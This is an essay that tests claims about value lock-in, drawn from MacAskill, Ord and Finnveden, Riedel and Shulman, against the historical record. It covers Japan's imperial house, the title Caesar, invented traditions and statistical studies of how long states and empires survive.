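# What historical persistence implies about value lock-in without advanced technology

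## What lock-in means and why the historical record matters to it

Value lock-in is the idea that one set of values could come to govern a society, or the whole world, and then stay in place for an extremely long time. Recently, the people asking whether any society has ever made its values effectively permanent have mostly been philosophers interested in the far future, such as William MacAskill and Toby Ord, rather than historians or anthropologists. Many of these philosophers accept longtermism, the view that improving the very long-run future is a key moral priority of our time. If values can be locked in, the ones that prevail when that happens will matter a great deal to everyone who comes later.

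A forecast of how long values might last needs some evidence of how long they have lasted, which only the historical record can supply. The obvious cases to examine are ancient Egypt, imperial China, the marriage rules of caste in South Asia, and the small foraging societies in which people lived for most of the human past. All of these lasted a long time by ordinary standards, but whether they come close to lock-in depends on the definition of lock-in, which varies among writers on the subject.

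### Values, norms, institutions and polities

A value is a judgement about what is good or important that guides people's choices, such as the conviction that children owe their parents obedience. A norm is a rule of behaviour that people expect of one another and enforce with praise or blame, such as waiting for the oldest person at the table to start eating. An institution is a lasting arrangement of rules and roles, such as a monarchy or a law court, that continues when the people in the roles change. A polity is a politically organized society under one government, such as the Roman Empire.

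Institutions and their values need to be distinguished because they can have very different lifespans. In Overcoming Bias' *MacAskill on Value Lock-In*, the economist Robin Hanson objects to MacAskill that firms, clubs, cities and nations are roughly immortal, yet their values often change greatly. Values can also outlast a government, as when invaders destroy it and then adopt the values of the people they conquered. The age of a state is therefore poor evidence, on its own, for the age of the values inside it. Deciding when an old value still counts as the same value is a separate problem. In Forethought's *Persistent Path-Dependence* (2025), MacAskill writes that the persistence of values matters much more than the survival of any particular ruler or regime.

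An outcome is path dependent if it depended on which of several possible earlier events occurred. For example, Brazilians speak Portuguese because Portugal, rather than Spain or France, colonised most of that coast. By contrast, the world would very probably still have farms even if the people of any one of the regions where agriculture began had never farmed. Ord (2020), in *The Precipice*, lists separate beginnings in the Middle East, east Asia, sub-Saharan Africa, New Guinea and the Americas. A value might likewise be ancient and widespread without depending much on any particular event or on anyone who fought for it.

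### Three definitions

Ord defines lock-in as key aspects of a civilization's future becoming almost impossible to change. He is writing about existential catastrophe, the permanent destruction of humanity's potential, and he sorts such catastrophes by the kind of inescapable future they lead to: a world without humans, a world without civilization, or a world in which civilization survives in a terrible form. Only the last of these has much to do with values.

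MacAskill's *What We Owe the Future* (2022) defines value lock-in as an event that causes one value system, or one set of value systems, to persist "for an extremely long time" (quoted in Reason's *What We Owe the Future Is Liberalism*). The book compares this to molten glass, which may at some point cool and set, after which its shape, beautiful or deformed, is much harder to change. Crooked Timber's *On What we Owe the Future, Part 3* (2022) opens with that passage. MacAskill thinks history tends to follow this pattern, malleable at first and rigid later.

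The third definition, from *AGI and Lock-in* (Finnveden, Riedel and Shulman, 2023), is based on uncertainty. AGI, or artificial general intelligence, here means AI that can do any task at least as well and as cheaply as a human. Under this definition, a feature of the world locks in at a particular time if its long-run outcome is notably uncertain before then and much less uncertain afterward, with far fewer possibilities keeping a non-trivial probability.

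The uncertainty in this definition is that of a hyper-informed observer, who has watched millions of similar civilizations run their course but still treats things like the weather, or the exact DNA of people not yet born, as random. An ignorant observer could be unsure about something that had long since become inevitable. The same definition applies to values. Global value lock-in happens when many different values might still end up guiding powerful actors beforehand, but afterwards all powerful actors hold values from a much smaller subset and are very unlikely to adopt any from outside it. The values of powerless people count only if those people have some prospect of gaining power.

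An invented case helps separate the three. Five clans live on an island with no contact with the rest of the world. Each has its own moral code, and an assembly of all adults can rewrite the island's law at any time by simple majority. A well-informed observer gives each code a one-in-five chance of being the law in the distant future. Then an epidemic kills nearly everybody outside one clan. The survivors bring up their children in their own code, the children are content with it, and the observer now puts its chances at 95 percent. The code remains the law for ten thousand years, during which the assembly keeps meeting but nobody proposes a change.

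On the definition in *AGI and Lock-in*, this is a lock-in that began with the epidemic. It is also a value lock-in on MacAskill's definition, if ten thousand years is long enough. It does not seem to be one on Ord's definition, since the islanders could always have changed their code with a single vote. One could reply that people brought up in this way could not really have voted otherwise, but that depends on what "could" means for people who have no wish to change. Finnveden, Riedel and Shulman depart from Ord for this reason. His definition works only once somebody has settled who has which options, and that is hard to settle for, say, beings whose makers gave them a dislike of certain changes. In Forethought's essay, MacAskill makes much the same complaint. He considers situations in which the powerful could change their minds but don't to be some of the central cases of lock-in.

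In a variant of the story, the epidemic never comes. Instead, one clan's code survives a challenge in the assembly in every generation, each time by a single vote, for ten thousand years. The code lasts just as long as in the original story, but the observer never has grounds for confidence about the distant future, so no lock-in occurs under the uncertainty definition. MacAskill's earlier wording is awkward to apply here, because a single value system persists but no single event causes it to.

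Historians who landed on the island at the end of the ten thousand years might well find the same law books in both versions. This makes it hard to learn about lock-in from the past. Historians can observe persistence, which means that a value, rule or institution remained in force over many generations, whatever the cause. But lock-in is a claim about how likely the alternatives were, and persistence alone doesn't establish that. One also needs to know what was holding the value in place, and how close it came to failing.

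The uncertainty definition also has problems. It does not distinguish a rash decision to fix somebody's current best guess from the settled views of a thoughtful society that remains open to argument, as its proponents concede. MacAskill calls it the best definition he knows, but adds that "notable" uncertainty and a "significant" reduction in it have no sharp boundaries, so lock-in becomes, in effect, a large amount of predictable path dependence. The definition also covers cases that few people would describe as locked in. For example, which of two rival countries comes to dominate the world might shape the far future permanently, even if the winner's system of government changes several times afterwards. *Persistent Path-Dependence* treats the inclusion of such cases as an advantage. A more recent paper, *Beyond Existential Risk* (2026), returns to a definition closer to the everyday sense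 of the word, in which a civilization enters a state, or comes within the pull of one, that it is extremely unlikely ever to leave.

### How long is "extremely long"?

Historians would call a dynasty of three centuries long-lived. The literature on lock-in works on a different scale.

Written records go back only about 5,000 years, as Ord notes. What We Owe The Future's *End Notes* give the common estimate that the first cities, defined as permanent settlements of at least 10,000 people, appeared 5,000 to 7,000 years ago. Uruk, in what is now Iraq, probably reached that size about 6,000 years ago. Ord puts the age of the human species at 200,000 years, while MacAskill puts it at 300,000, which he describes as the current expert consensus. A typical mammal species lasts around a million years. Ord expects the Earth to stay habitable for roughly another billion years. MacAskill uses a more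 cautious 500 million years for humans, because nobody is sure when plants will run short of carbon dioxide or the oceans will evaporate.

| Span | Years | Generations of 25 years |
|---|---|---|
| One human generation | 25 | 1 |
| Written records | about 5,000 | 200 |
| *Homo sapiens* so far | 200,000 to 300,000 | 8,000 to 12,000 |
| Typical mammal species | about 1 million | 40,000 |
| Remaining time on a habitable Earth | 500 million to 1 billion | 20 million to 40 million |

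Lock-in arguments concern the bottom two rows and beyond. Finnveden, Riedel and Shulman allow that global value lock-in can eventually end, but only if it lasts at least millions of years, and they think institutions built on AGI could plausibly preserve values for trillions of years. On his blog Cold Takes, Holden Karnofsky uses "lock-in" to mean that key features of society, such as who holds power or which ideologies dominate, stay fixed indefinitely, plausibly for billions of years. He calls the opposite "dynamism", which includes change over decades, centuries or millennia. By that standard, a religion that ruled an empire for three thousand years and then gave way would be an example of dynamism.

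A value could outlast every state ever founded and still be unlikely to last a million years. Suppose it has an even chance of surviving any given 5,000 years, the whole span of written history, and that its odds don't change with age. To last a million years, it must survive 200 such spans in a row. The chance of that is one half to the 200th power, or about 6 in 10^61, which is effectively zero. Even if the chance for each span were 99 percent, far higher than anyone could infer from a single survival, the chance of lasting a million years would be only about 13 percent. These figures assume constant odds, which may well be wrong.

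The philosopher Michael Plant finds the same gap in the book's longest historical example, the campaign against slavery, in his review *William MacAskill, What We Owe The Future* (2023). He doubts that abolition depended on the early abolitionists, but generously supposes that they brought it forward by 300 years. He says this would be a magnificent achievement, but a disappointingly short period for someone who wants to show that people can shape the world a million years from now.

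No human society can have met a million-year standard yet, since the species is at most about a third of that age. But if lock-in is a fall in uncertainty, one could have occurred thousands of years ago, with nearly all of its consequences still to come. Some past changes do look permanent. Early humans hunted many large animals to extinction, which is one of MacAskill's examples of people altering the long-run future. Unlike an extinction, which lasts without anyone's effort, a value lasts only as long as each new generation adopts it or somebody compels them to act on it.

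### Two inferences from the same past

One reading of the historical record is that the effects of events short of extinction will fade over the long run, because none have lasted so far. *Beyond Existential Risk* calls this view "persistence skepticism". Plant similarly argues that MacAskill's book contains no convincing case of a past change that was significant, persistent and dependent on what particular people did. Plant also argues that past failure to make such changes is reason to expect more failure, unless someone can identify what is different now.

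The opposing reading is that past orders ended for specific reasons, such as foreign conquest, the deaths of leaders, new technology and rebellion, and that people may one day be able to prevent these. Finnveden, Riedel and Shulman conclude that past instability is not strong evidence that future stability is impossible, because AGI, perhaps together with a world government, could remove most of the known causes of instability.

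## When a value or institution counts as the same one after centuries

Whether a value or institution has lasted depends on what must stay fixed for it to count as the same one. One historian could say that Japan's monarchy is about 1,500 years old, and another that it has become a new institution several times, most recently in 1947, even if they agree about every event in its history.

MacAskill faces this problem in his essay for Forethought, where he considers defining a society as locked in if its state, at some level of detail, is very likely to persist. A permissive test of persistence would include cases that aren't lock-in, while a strict one would exclude a society trapped in an endless cycle of booms and busts, because its condition keeps changing. He also suggests that the American founders' liberal values have persisted for roughly 250 years "in modified but recognisable form".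 How impressive that persistence is depends on how much modification one allows.

### Five things that can last

At least five things can last independently of one another. A name is the word people use for an office, a group or a doctrine. A text is a fixed form of words, such as a statute or a prayer. A practice is something people repeatedly do. A social function is what an institution does for its society, such as settling disputes or training priests. Authority over conduct is the power to make people act differently than they otherwise would.

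British lawyers' wigs show how a practice can continue while its meaning changes. The historian Eric Hobsbawm points out that the wigs could hardly have acquired their modern significance until other people stopped wearing them (introduction to Hobsbawm and Ranger, *The Invention of Tradition*, 1983). He also cites universities as institutions that kept their name but became very different. German students used to leave a university town together when they quarrelled with it. Historians have recorded fifty of these walkouts between 1800 and 1848 but only six between 1848 and 1973, by which time the students were older, came from more middle-class families and could move freely between universities.

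For value lock-in, it matters most whether a value still governs how people act. A surviving name or text is weak evidence that the values once attached to it still guide anyone with power.

### The Japanese imperial house

Historians can date Japan's emperors securely from 539 onward, and by the usual account one family has held the throne ever since. But the family has often lacked power. From the mid-ninth century, the Fujiwara family governed as regents for about two hundred years. From 1086, retired emperors often ruled in place of the reigning ones. Military rulers called shoguns then governed for most of the period from 1185 to 1868. For part of that time the shoguns were figureheads too, and another family ruled as their regents. Today elected cabinets govern, and the postwar constitution gives the emperor no political power.

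When the former emperor Kokaku died in 1840, the court was so weak that it had to ask the Tokugawa shoguns for permission to add the title *tenno* ("emperor") to his posthumous name, according to Luke Roberts's *The Diverse Political Languages of Edo-Period Histories*. For more than 500 years, the names of dead emperors had ended in *-in*, a suffix that warriors and well-off commoners also used. Kokaku had spent much of his reign trying to increase the court's power. In 1789 he sought the title of retired emperor for his father, who had never reigned, but the shogunate refused.

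Modern historians disagree about when the older usage lapsed. Watanabe Hiroshi puts the last *tenno* in the thirteenth century, while Fujita Satoru puts him in the tenth. Roberts thinks there was no turning point. Courtiers used the two endings loosely, sometimes for the same emperor, and nobody at the time seems to have thought the change important. It mattered only later, when writers wanted to restore the emperor's dignity. So people can exaggerate breaks with the past as well as continuity.

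The list of emperors also partly reflects later editing. In 1221, a boy of about four lost the throne after less than three months, when the shogunate's forces won a civil war. People later called him "the half emperor", and he received an imperial name only in 1871.

The enthronement ceremonies have changed too. Breen (2020), in *The Quality of Emperorship in 21st Century Japan*, compares two of them. In 1847, the emperor Komei wore Chinese court dress, recited Buddhist words and made ritual hand gestures as he merged his body with that of the Great Sun Buddha. In 1868, his son, the Meiji emperor, began the day with offerings to the Sun Goddess, from whom the imperial family claims descent. He made them at a palace shrine where, as far as Breen knows, no early modern emperor had worshipped. Ministers of the new government attended what had previously been a private Kyoto court event.

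The ceremonies for Emperor Naruhito's accession in 2019 derive from those of 1868 and the following decades, though they looked far older. Some parts are old, however. The rite in which a new emperor shares the first fruits of the harvest with the Sun Goddess already helped to confirm an emperor's position in 1221, when a boy emperor lost the throne before he had performed it.

The justification for the monarchy has changed at least as much as the ceremonies. Before 1945, the emperor worshipped the Sun Goddess in this rite because she authorized his right to rule. Under the present constitution, his position derives from the will of the people, and he is "the symbol of the State and of the unity of the people". The constitution does not define "symbol", so Emperor Akihito, who reigned from 1989 to 2019, had to work out its meaning for himself. He settled on praying for the people and being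 with them.

In Japan, the imperial dynasty, its office and some of its ritual lasted. For long periods the court also kept the function of granting titles, even to the shoguns. The dynasty may have survived partly because it seldom governed, which gave ambitious men little reason to destroy it. If so, its age is weak evidence of how long anyone can keep values in control of a country.

### Caesar, kaiser and tsar

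The name Caesar survived for centuries while its meaning changed. It began as a family name, which Julius Caesar's heir Octavius took when he was adopted. When Galba took it after Nero's death in AD 68, he had no family claim to it, and it was becoming a title. From 293, a caesar was a junior emperor. In Constantinople, the title later became a court rank that emperors gave to their relatives, and it eventually fell to fourth in order of precedence.

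Bulgarian rulers adopted tsar, a Slavic form of Caesar, as the title for a monarch equal to a Roman emperor. The same title could therefore mean an emperor in Bulgaria and someone ranked well below the emperor in Constantinople. The Ottoman sultan Mehmed II claimed the title of Caesar after he conquered Constantinople in 1453. Germany had a kaiser until 1918, and Bulgaria had a tsar until 1946.

The name lasted about two thousand years, but no territory, religion or rule of succession lasted with it. The monarchs who used it mostly shared a wish to be seen as the equals or heirs of Rome. Because the sound of a name is arbitrary, the similarity between "Caesar", "kaiser" and "tsar" is strong evidence that people copied the name from one another, but weak evidence about how any of them governed.

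### Coarse and fine descriptions

An institution will nearly always seem to last longer under a broad description than under a detailed one. Whenever Japan is a hereditary monarchy in which only men may reign, it is also a hereditary monarchy, so the broader description must hold for at least as long as the narrower one. Each row in the table adds a condition to the row above it.

| Description of Japan | Unbroken run | Years |
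|---|---|---|
| A hereditary monarchy | 539 to the present | about 1,490 |
| … in which the law lets only men reign | 1889 to the present | 137 |
| … and the monarch has no political power under the constitution | 1947 to the present | 79 |
| … and a princess who marries a commoner must leave the imperial family | 1947 to 2026 | 79 |

The last of these runs ended on July 17, 2026, when Japan's parliament let princesses keep their status after marrying commoners, according to The Straits Times' *Japan revises law on imperial succession, but woman emperor still barred*. The other three descriptions remained true.

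Japan first barred women from reigning by law in 1889, according to News On Japan's *Japan Revises Imperial Law to Keep Married Women in Royal Family*. Eight women had reigned before then, the last of them from 1762 to 1770. The same article gives the traditional reply that none of the eight began a new maternal line. On that view, succession through fathers is what has always stayed the same. Supporters of the 2026 law call the male bloodline the only source of the emperor's authority and legitimacy, as The Free Press Journal reported in *Japan Approves Male-Only Imperial Succession Law, Fueling Debate Over Princess Aiko's Future*. But the male line used to depend on concubines, who were the mothers of nearly half of Japan's emperors until the custom ended about a century ago.

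Whether an institution counts as the same one after centuries can depend heavily on which features are used to define it. Suppose an institution has ten features, each with a 90 percent chance of surviving any given century, independently of the others. The chance that all ten survive for five centuries is about half a percent, while the chance that at least one does is about 99.99 percent. Observers will therefore almost always find continuity if they look back, pick a feature that survived and call it the essence of the institution.

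No single level of detail is right for describing a value or institution, but a useful description is narrow enough to exclude some futures that people want to reach or avoid. "People obey some authority or other" may have been true for as long as there have been states, but it fits nearly every government anyone has loved or hated.

### Reinvention, restoration and invented tradition

A value or institution present at the beginning and end of a long period may not have persisted in between. The Maya and the Egyptians both had kings, but neither learned kingship from the other. The claim that kingship has lasted for five thousand years combines many separate histories. Independent reinvention is evidence that similar circumstances tend to produce similar institutions, which counts against path dependence, as do the separate beginnings of farming.

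Restoration is different again. England abolished its monarchy in 1649 and brought it back in 1660, and officials then numbered the new king's years from 1649, as if he had been reigning all along. The restorers needed something to work from, and they had a living heir and many people who remembered the old arrangements. A restoration might show that a society tends strongly to return to an earlier state, but it also shows that the earlier state was not secure, since somebody had ended it.

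People sometimes revive or create a practice and claim a continuity with the past that is mostly false. Hobsbawm and Ranger call this an "invented tradition". Hobsbawm defines it as a set of ritual or symbolic practices, governed by accepted rules, that aims to instil certain values through repetition and so implies continuity with the past. He calls this continuity "largely factitious". Britain's royal Christmas broadcast, for example, dates from 1932, and much of the monarchy's apparently ancient pageantry took its modern form only in the late nineteenth and twentieth centuries.

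Hobsbawm distinguishes tradition, which is supposed never to change, from custom, which can change substantially as long as people can reconcile the result with precedent. For example, what judges do is custom, and the wigs and robes they wear are tradition. Villagers who claimed a right to common land "from time immemorial" were often describing the current balance of power between themselves and their lords rather than any historical fact. An appeal to a right's age may therefore be evidence of a present dispute, but it is weak evidence of how old the right is.

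He also thinks that a movement to revive a tradition is a sign that the tradition has been broken, because nobody needs to revive a way of life that people are still living. For example, people stopped composing English folk carols in the seventeenth century, and middle-class collectors later revived them for churches and women's institutes. Old forms are therefore tricky evidence of continuity, because the resemblance could hide a long gap. Egyptian kings revived the styles of much earlier reigns, and the drafters of a new constitution may copy clauses from an old one.

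Scholars still dispute how much of Japan's modern monarchy has ancient roots and how much is recent invention. Fujitani argues in *Splendid Monarchy* that the monarchy as we know it is a modern creation, with trappings imported from the royal courts of nineteenth-century Europe. A review of the book lists this question among the livelier controversies in the field. The answer probably differs for the dynasty, the harvest rite and the public ceremonies.

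### Four questions for any historical case

A claim that something lasted for centuries becomes much more informative about lock-in once it comes with answers to four questions.

1. What stayed fixed? It could be a name, a text, a practice, a function or real authority, described more or less finely. It helps to choose the description before looking at what survived.

2. Over whom did it hold? Before 1868, only princes, courtiers and ritual specialists attended a Japanese enthronement. Even educated people did not all rank the emperor in the same way. Roberts describes a seventeenth-century history, written for the Tokugawa, whose authors left a respectful blank space before the names of Tokugawa rulers but not before those of emperors.

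3. Were rivals available? Forethought lists competition between people, countries and ideologies among the causes of change. A value that survives where nobody has met an alternative, or where rulers keep foreigners out, as the Tokugawa largely did, has passed an easier test than one that survives among competitors. A rival can also be popular and still lose. In a Kyodo News poll in May 2026, 83 percent of respondents supported allowing female emperors, two months before parliament kept the ban.

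4. Could the outcome have been otherwise? In 2005, a government panel recommended that women and their descendants be able to inherit the Japanese throne. The proposal lost momentum after Prince Hisahito, the first boy born into the family in four decades, arrived in 2006. Had he been a girl, the men-only rule might well have ended after less than 120 years.

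## How long states have lasted, and what survival statistics can show

Historians have dated the rise and fall of several hundred states. Nobody has done the same for values, so states are the best place to start when asking whether things become more secure with age. If a value were locked in, its risk of ending would fall to almost nothing and stay there. A similar fall in risk among old states would suggest that age alone can bring security.

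### Hazard rates and survival curves

A hazard rate is the chance that something ends in the next year (or other unit of time), given that it has lasted until now. Few people die at the age of 100 because few live that long, but the hazard rate at that age is high because anyone who reaches it has a high chance of dying within the year. A person's hazard rate for death doubles about every six or seven years, according to Washington State University's *Aging societies more vulnerable to collapse*.

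A survival curve gives the share of a group that still exists at each age. Suppose 1,000 states each face a hazard, or chance of ending, of 1 percent a year, whatever their age. After 69 years about half of them remain, after 138 years about a quarter, and after 500 years about seven states. They last 100 years on average, which is one divided by the hazard.

If the hazard is constant and the average life is m years, the chance of lasting at least t years is e^(−t/m). This is an exponential distribution, which statisticians call memoryless because a state that has lasted 500 years has the same chance of surviving another century as one founded yesterday. Haywood, Khmaladze and Brownrigg found in *Here today, gone tomorrow* that the reigns of Chinese emperors follow this pattern.

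If the hazard rises with age, as it does for adult humans, the group is ageing. If it falls, members that survive their early years have better prospects than newcomers.

### Do states age?

Arbesman (2011), in *The Life-Spans of Empires*, found no sign that empires became more likely to end as they aged. The 41 empires he studied, from between 3000 BC and AD 600, lasted 220 years on average, and an exponential curve described their lifespans well. In his list, reprinted in Discover's *The fall of empires as an exponential distribution*, 18 of the 41 empires (44 percent) lasted at least 200 years. Six of those 18 (33 percent) reached 400 years, and two of those six (33 percent) reached 600. If the risk of ending were constant and the average lifespan were 220 years, about 40 percent would survive each 200-year step. The observed shares are fairly close to that for such small numbers, although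 Discover notes that more complicated formulas fit the data more closely.

The durations come from the political scientist Rein Taagepera, who plotted the areas of empires against time in *Size and Duration of Empires* (1978) and defined their durations from the results. A more recent work in the same tradition, *More People, Fewer States*, counts the years an empire spent with at least half its maximum area. An empire can shrink below such a threshold long before its government falls, which may be why Arbesman's list gives the Byzantine Empire only 350 years. The areas can also be doubtful. Book and Sword's *Be Careful with Rein Taagepera's Lists of Largest Empires* (2020) objects that nobody knows enough about the empire of the Medes, in ancient Iran, to estimate its size.

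Arbesman's result held up in a larger sample. In *On the Life Cycle of Empires*, Ciliberti (2025) examined 168 empires from the last five thousand years. They lasted 298 years on average, with a median of 210, and an exponential distribution with that average would have a median of 207. A formal test found no significant departure from the exponential distribution, though Ciliberti notes that this doesn't prove the distribution is exponential. He concludes that long survival does not make an empire more stable. One explanation is that empires compete with neighbours who are also adapting, so an advantage gained in one century may be worthless in the next.

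The largest study, *The vulnerability of aging states* (Scheffer, van Nes and colleagues, 2023), found instead that the risk of termination rose steeply over roughly the first two centuries of a state's life and then levelled off. Its main dataset covered 324 states between 2000 BC and AD 1800. The researchers found the same pattern among 291 polities in Seshat, a databank that historians and archaeologists maintain. Luke Kemp, a co-author, writes in *Why societies grow more fragile and vulnerable to collapse as time passes* (reprinted in Bangladesh Post, 2025) that the pattern also remained when they excluded dynasties, which tend to be short-lived. Marten Scheffer told Resource that the form of government made very little difference (*Civilisations have a 200-year average lifespan*, 2023).

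The 324 states come from *The Mortality of States (MOROS) Dataset* (Kemp, 2024). Kemp and an assistant built the dataset from Taagepera's surveys, Seshat, an encyclopedia of empires and a database of modern wars, then added cases from specialist works. In the dataset, a state is a set of central institutions that impose rules on the population of a territory and extract resources from it by force. A state's termination date is the approximate date at which historians place a significant change in its form, function or sovereignty.

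That definition covers the total collapse of a society, but also a coup that put a new dynasty on the Chinese throne and Rome's change from a republic to an empire. Many of these "deaths" might have made little difference to what people valued.

Wand (2024), in *A Bayesian Approach to Survivorship Bias in Historical Data Analysis*, suggests a simpler explanation for the apparent safety of young states, which is that short-lived states are missing from the data. A state that fell within a few years may have left nothing for archaeologists to find, or historians may have classified it as a rebellion. Historians usually treat England's eleven-year republic, for example, as an interruption of the monarchy. Researchers also sampled Seshat mostly at 100-year intervals, so a brief state could easily fall between two samples.

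Suppose that historians know of only one in five of the states that lasted 10 years, but nearly all of those that lasted 200. Young states would then seem safer than old ones, even if every state had the same constant risk of ending. Wand modelled this by multiplying an exponential distribution by a chance of discovery that rises with a state's age. The model fitted the MOROS data about as well as Scheffer's model of rising risk, with the same number of adjustable parameters, and fitted the Seshat data slightly worse. Wand does not claim to have refuted Scheffer's result. But since the two models fit almost equally well, we can't tell from lifespans alone whether states become more likely to end as they age.

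What happens after the first two centuries matters more for lock-in, and the studies largely agree about that period. None found that states become safer as they age. Scheffer and colleagues found that the risk of ending was roughly constant among older states, while Arbesman and Ciliberti found that it was roughly constant at every age.

### What might weaken an older state

Scheffer and colleagues propose four mechanisms by which states could lose resilience: environmental degradation, increasing complexity, growing inequality, and institutions that extract wealth for a few. All of these can build up slowly, so a drought that a young state would have survived might bring down an old one, even if people later blame only the drought.

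Their evidence for this is indirect. Complex systems often recover more slowly from shocks as they approach a sudden change. Researchers have found that the populations of Europe's first farmers and the Pueblo societies of the American Southwest took longer to recover from droughts and other shocks shortly before they collapsed. But Europe's first farmers had no states, and for most premodern states the necessary data don't exist, as Scheffer acknowledged to Resource.

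In *A Generalized Gompertz Law for the Rise and Fall of Empires*, Roman, Jayakumar and Wiesner (2026) express the idea of rising complexity as a formula. An empire's territory x grows at the rate rx(1 − e^(αt)), where r sets the pace of change and α is the rate at which the administrative burden compounds. Time t is measured from the empire's peak, so territory grows before the peak and shrinks after it. They fit the curve to fourteen empires. They cite as supporting evidence the growth of Britain's Colonial Service from about 1,000 officers around 1900 to nearly 18,000 posts in 1954, a rate close to the one they infer from Britain's territory.

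The fit is less impressive than it looks. Before fitting, Roman and colleagues smoothed out sudden losses of territory that they considered implausible, such as Portugal's loss of 90 percent of its area between 1820 and 1822, although Brazil did declare independence in 1822. Their formula also cannot represent an empire that settles at a stable size, so it cannot show that decline was inevitable.

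Many states end because a neighbour absorbs them, which may have little to do with their age. In the simulation in *Retrodicting the rise, spread, and fall of large-scale states*, 30 percent of states ended in an internal crisis caused by too few positions for a growing elite, and other states annexed the rest. The largest empires had few rivals strong enough to invade them, yet all of them ended in an internal crisis. This is only a model, but it is a reason to doubt that a state without rivals would be safe.

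### How an order can outlive its states

If states face a constant hazard and last 220 years on average, the chance that a given state lasts 3,000 years is about one in 800,000 (e^(−3,000/220)). With Ciliberti's average of 298 years, the chance is about one in 24,000. MOROS now covers a little over 440 states, so on either figure we would expect none of them to have lasted that long.

Egypt nevertheless had pharaohs for about 3,000 years. Arbesman's list divides Egypt into several empires, none of which lasted more than 500 years: the Old, Middle and New Empires, the Late Period and the Ptolemaic kingdom. The office of pharaoh passed from one to the next, sometimes after a long gap.

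A cultural order (a connected set of values, offices and practices) can outlive a state if the new rulers have a use for it. For instance, a conqueror who wants taxes has reason to keep the clerks who know how to collect them. Suppose states last 220 years on average, and an order is at risk only when its state falls. The order's hazard is then the state's hazard multiplied by the share of falls that also destroy the order.

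| Share of state falls that the order survives | Average life of the order | Chance of lasting 3,000 years |
|---|---|---|
| None | 220 years | 1 in 800,000 |
| Half | 440 years | 1 in 900 |
| 90 percent | 2,200 years | 26 percent |
| 99 percent | 22,000 years | 87 percent |

An order that survives nine out of ten conquests and coups therefore has a reasonable chance of lasting as long as the pharaohs did, even though no state in the model is especially durable. But even an order that survives 99 percent of state falls would have only about 2 chances in 10^20 of lasting a million years.

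Nobody seems to have measured how often cultural orders survive the fall of their state, and the share surely varies from one order to another. Taagepera observes that collapsed empires tended to give way to successors with a different name, cultural identity and geographical focus, which suggests that the share may often be low. The model also leaves out orders that end while their state survives, as when the Roman Empire changed its official religion.

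Civilizations may not become safer with age either. *The Pattern of Agrarian Civilization Survivorship and Its Consequences* finds that they follow what ecologists call a Type II survival pattern, in which the risk of death is the same at every age. "Civilization" is an even vaguer term than "state", though, so the start and end dates are presumably less reliable.

### Predicting the future from age alone

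Anyone forecasting how long a custom will last usually lacks data on similar customs. In 1993, the astrophysicist J. Richard Gott proposed a rule that needs only the custom's age. Under this rule, something that has lasted T years has a T/(T + t) chance of lasting at least another t years.

The rule assumes that the observer arrives at a random moment in the thing's life. There is an even chance that this moment falls in the first half of that life, which leaves at least as much time ahead as behind, and a one-in-four chance that it falls in the first quarter, which leaves at least three times as much. In general, something that has already lasted T years will last at least another t years if the moment falls in the first T/(T + t) of its life, and the chance of this is T/(T + t).

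Gott thought of the method in 1969 while visiting the Berlin Wall, which was then eight years old. Under the rule, the wall had an 8/28, or 29 percent, chance of standing at least another 20 years. It came down about 20 years after his visit.

For a marriage custom that is 1,900 years old, the rule gives a 50 percent chance of lasting another 1,900 years and about a 0.2 percent chance of lasting another million. If the custom instead had the same risk of ending every year, with an average life of 220 years, its chance of lasting another 1,900 years would be about one in 5,600.

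These forecasts differ so much because the constant-hazard calculation takes the hazard as known, while Gott's rule treats survival as evidence about it. For example, if 100 fragile customs have a hazard of 2 percent a year and 100 sturdy ones have a hazard of 0.2 percent, the average hazard is 1.1 percent. A century later, about 13 fragile and 82 sturdy customs would remain, and the average hazard would be below 0.5 percent. The average falls because most of the fragile customs have disappeared, not because any custom has become safer, so a custom's survival is a reason to think it is sturdy.

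*Theories and Models* describes a similar idea, Lindy's law, which Nassim Taleb extended to all non-perishable things, including human projects and civilizations. On this view, the longer such things have lasted, the longer one should expect them to continue. The data on states offer little support for this, since a state's risk of ending does not appear to fall with age. Customs might behave differently, but nobody has a comparable dataset for them.

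Several of the assumptions behind Gott's rule can fail:

- The moment of observation may not be random. A guest at a wedding shouldn't use the rule to predict how long the marriage will last, because guests always arrive at the beginning. Someone who picks a custom because it is famously old has the opposite problem.
- The observer may know something besides the custom's age. If young people are already abandoning the custom, its 1,900 years are a poor guide.
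- The thing may have a natural limit. The rule gives an 80-year-old person an even chance of reaching 160.
- The age may be wrong, or the custom may have changed so much that it no longer counts as the same one. If it is really 950 years old, its chance of lasting another million years drops to about 0.1 percent.

The rule also has the strange result that the expected remaining life of anything is infinite, because very small chances of extremely long lives add up without limit. The 0.2 percent figure for a million years therefore deserves little weight. It comes from the formula alone, since nobody has observed any custom for more than a few thousand years.

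### Who gets onto the list

People notice long-lived orders because they have lasted. Suppose that 1,000 customs each have an even chance of surviving any given century. After ten centuries, about one would remain on average. Scholars studying it would probably find features that seemed to explain its success, such as strict priests or remote mountains, even though it survived by luck. To learn whether strict priests make a custom last, they would have to know how many of the 999 lost customs also had them.

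Ancient Egypt and imperial China are famous partly because they lasted, so we can't infer from them how long a typical order lasts. They do show what is possible, and historians can look for direct evidence of how each order survived particular threats. Such evidence is more convincing than finding that a survivor had a particular trait. Selection also affects the larger datasets. A chart of nearly 700 polities in *Cliopatria*, a database of political entities, shows that most lasted a few centuries, but it leaves out any that lasted less than 50 years.

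Deciding when a state began and ended also takes judgement. The end of the Byzantine Empire can be dated to 1453, when the Ottomans took Constantinople, or to 1204, when crusaders sacked the city and divided up the empire's territory. Scheffer and colleagues handled such disputes by using both early and late estimates. Elam, in what is now Iran, is a harder case. It lasted 1,000 years on Arbesman's list and about 2,000 on Ciliberti's, while Kemp left it out of MOROS, along with 29 other polities whose dates or statehood were too uncertain.

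How researchers decide where one state ends and the next begins can matter just as much. In Ciliberti's data, the Roman and Byzantine empires count as one long-lived state, but each Chinese dynasty counts separately. Counting the Chinese dynasties as one state would replace a series of fairly ordinary lifespans with one of about 2,000 years, including interruptions. To reduce this problem, the Centre for the Study of Existential Risk at Cambridge, or CSER, describes a stricter version of MOROS in which a state ends only if it loses its independence for more than 25 years.

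Nobody knows how long cases that are still running will eventually last, which is partly why Scheffer and colleagues left out recent states. Dropping every survivor from a list makes lifespans look too short, which matters especially for recent things such as national constitutions. Suppose ten customs began in 1600. Six ended after an average of 100 years, and four continue in 2026. If the hazard is constant, it is better to estimate the average lifespan by dividing the total number of years all ten have lasted by the number of endings. This gives 2,304 divided by 6, or 384 years, instead of 100.

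## How far distant events still shape values today

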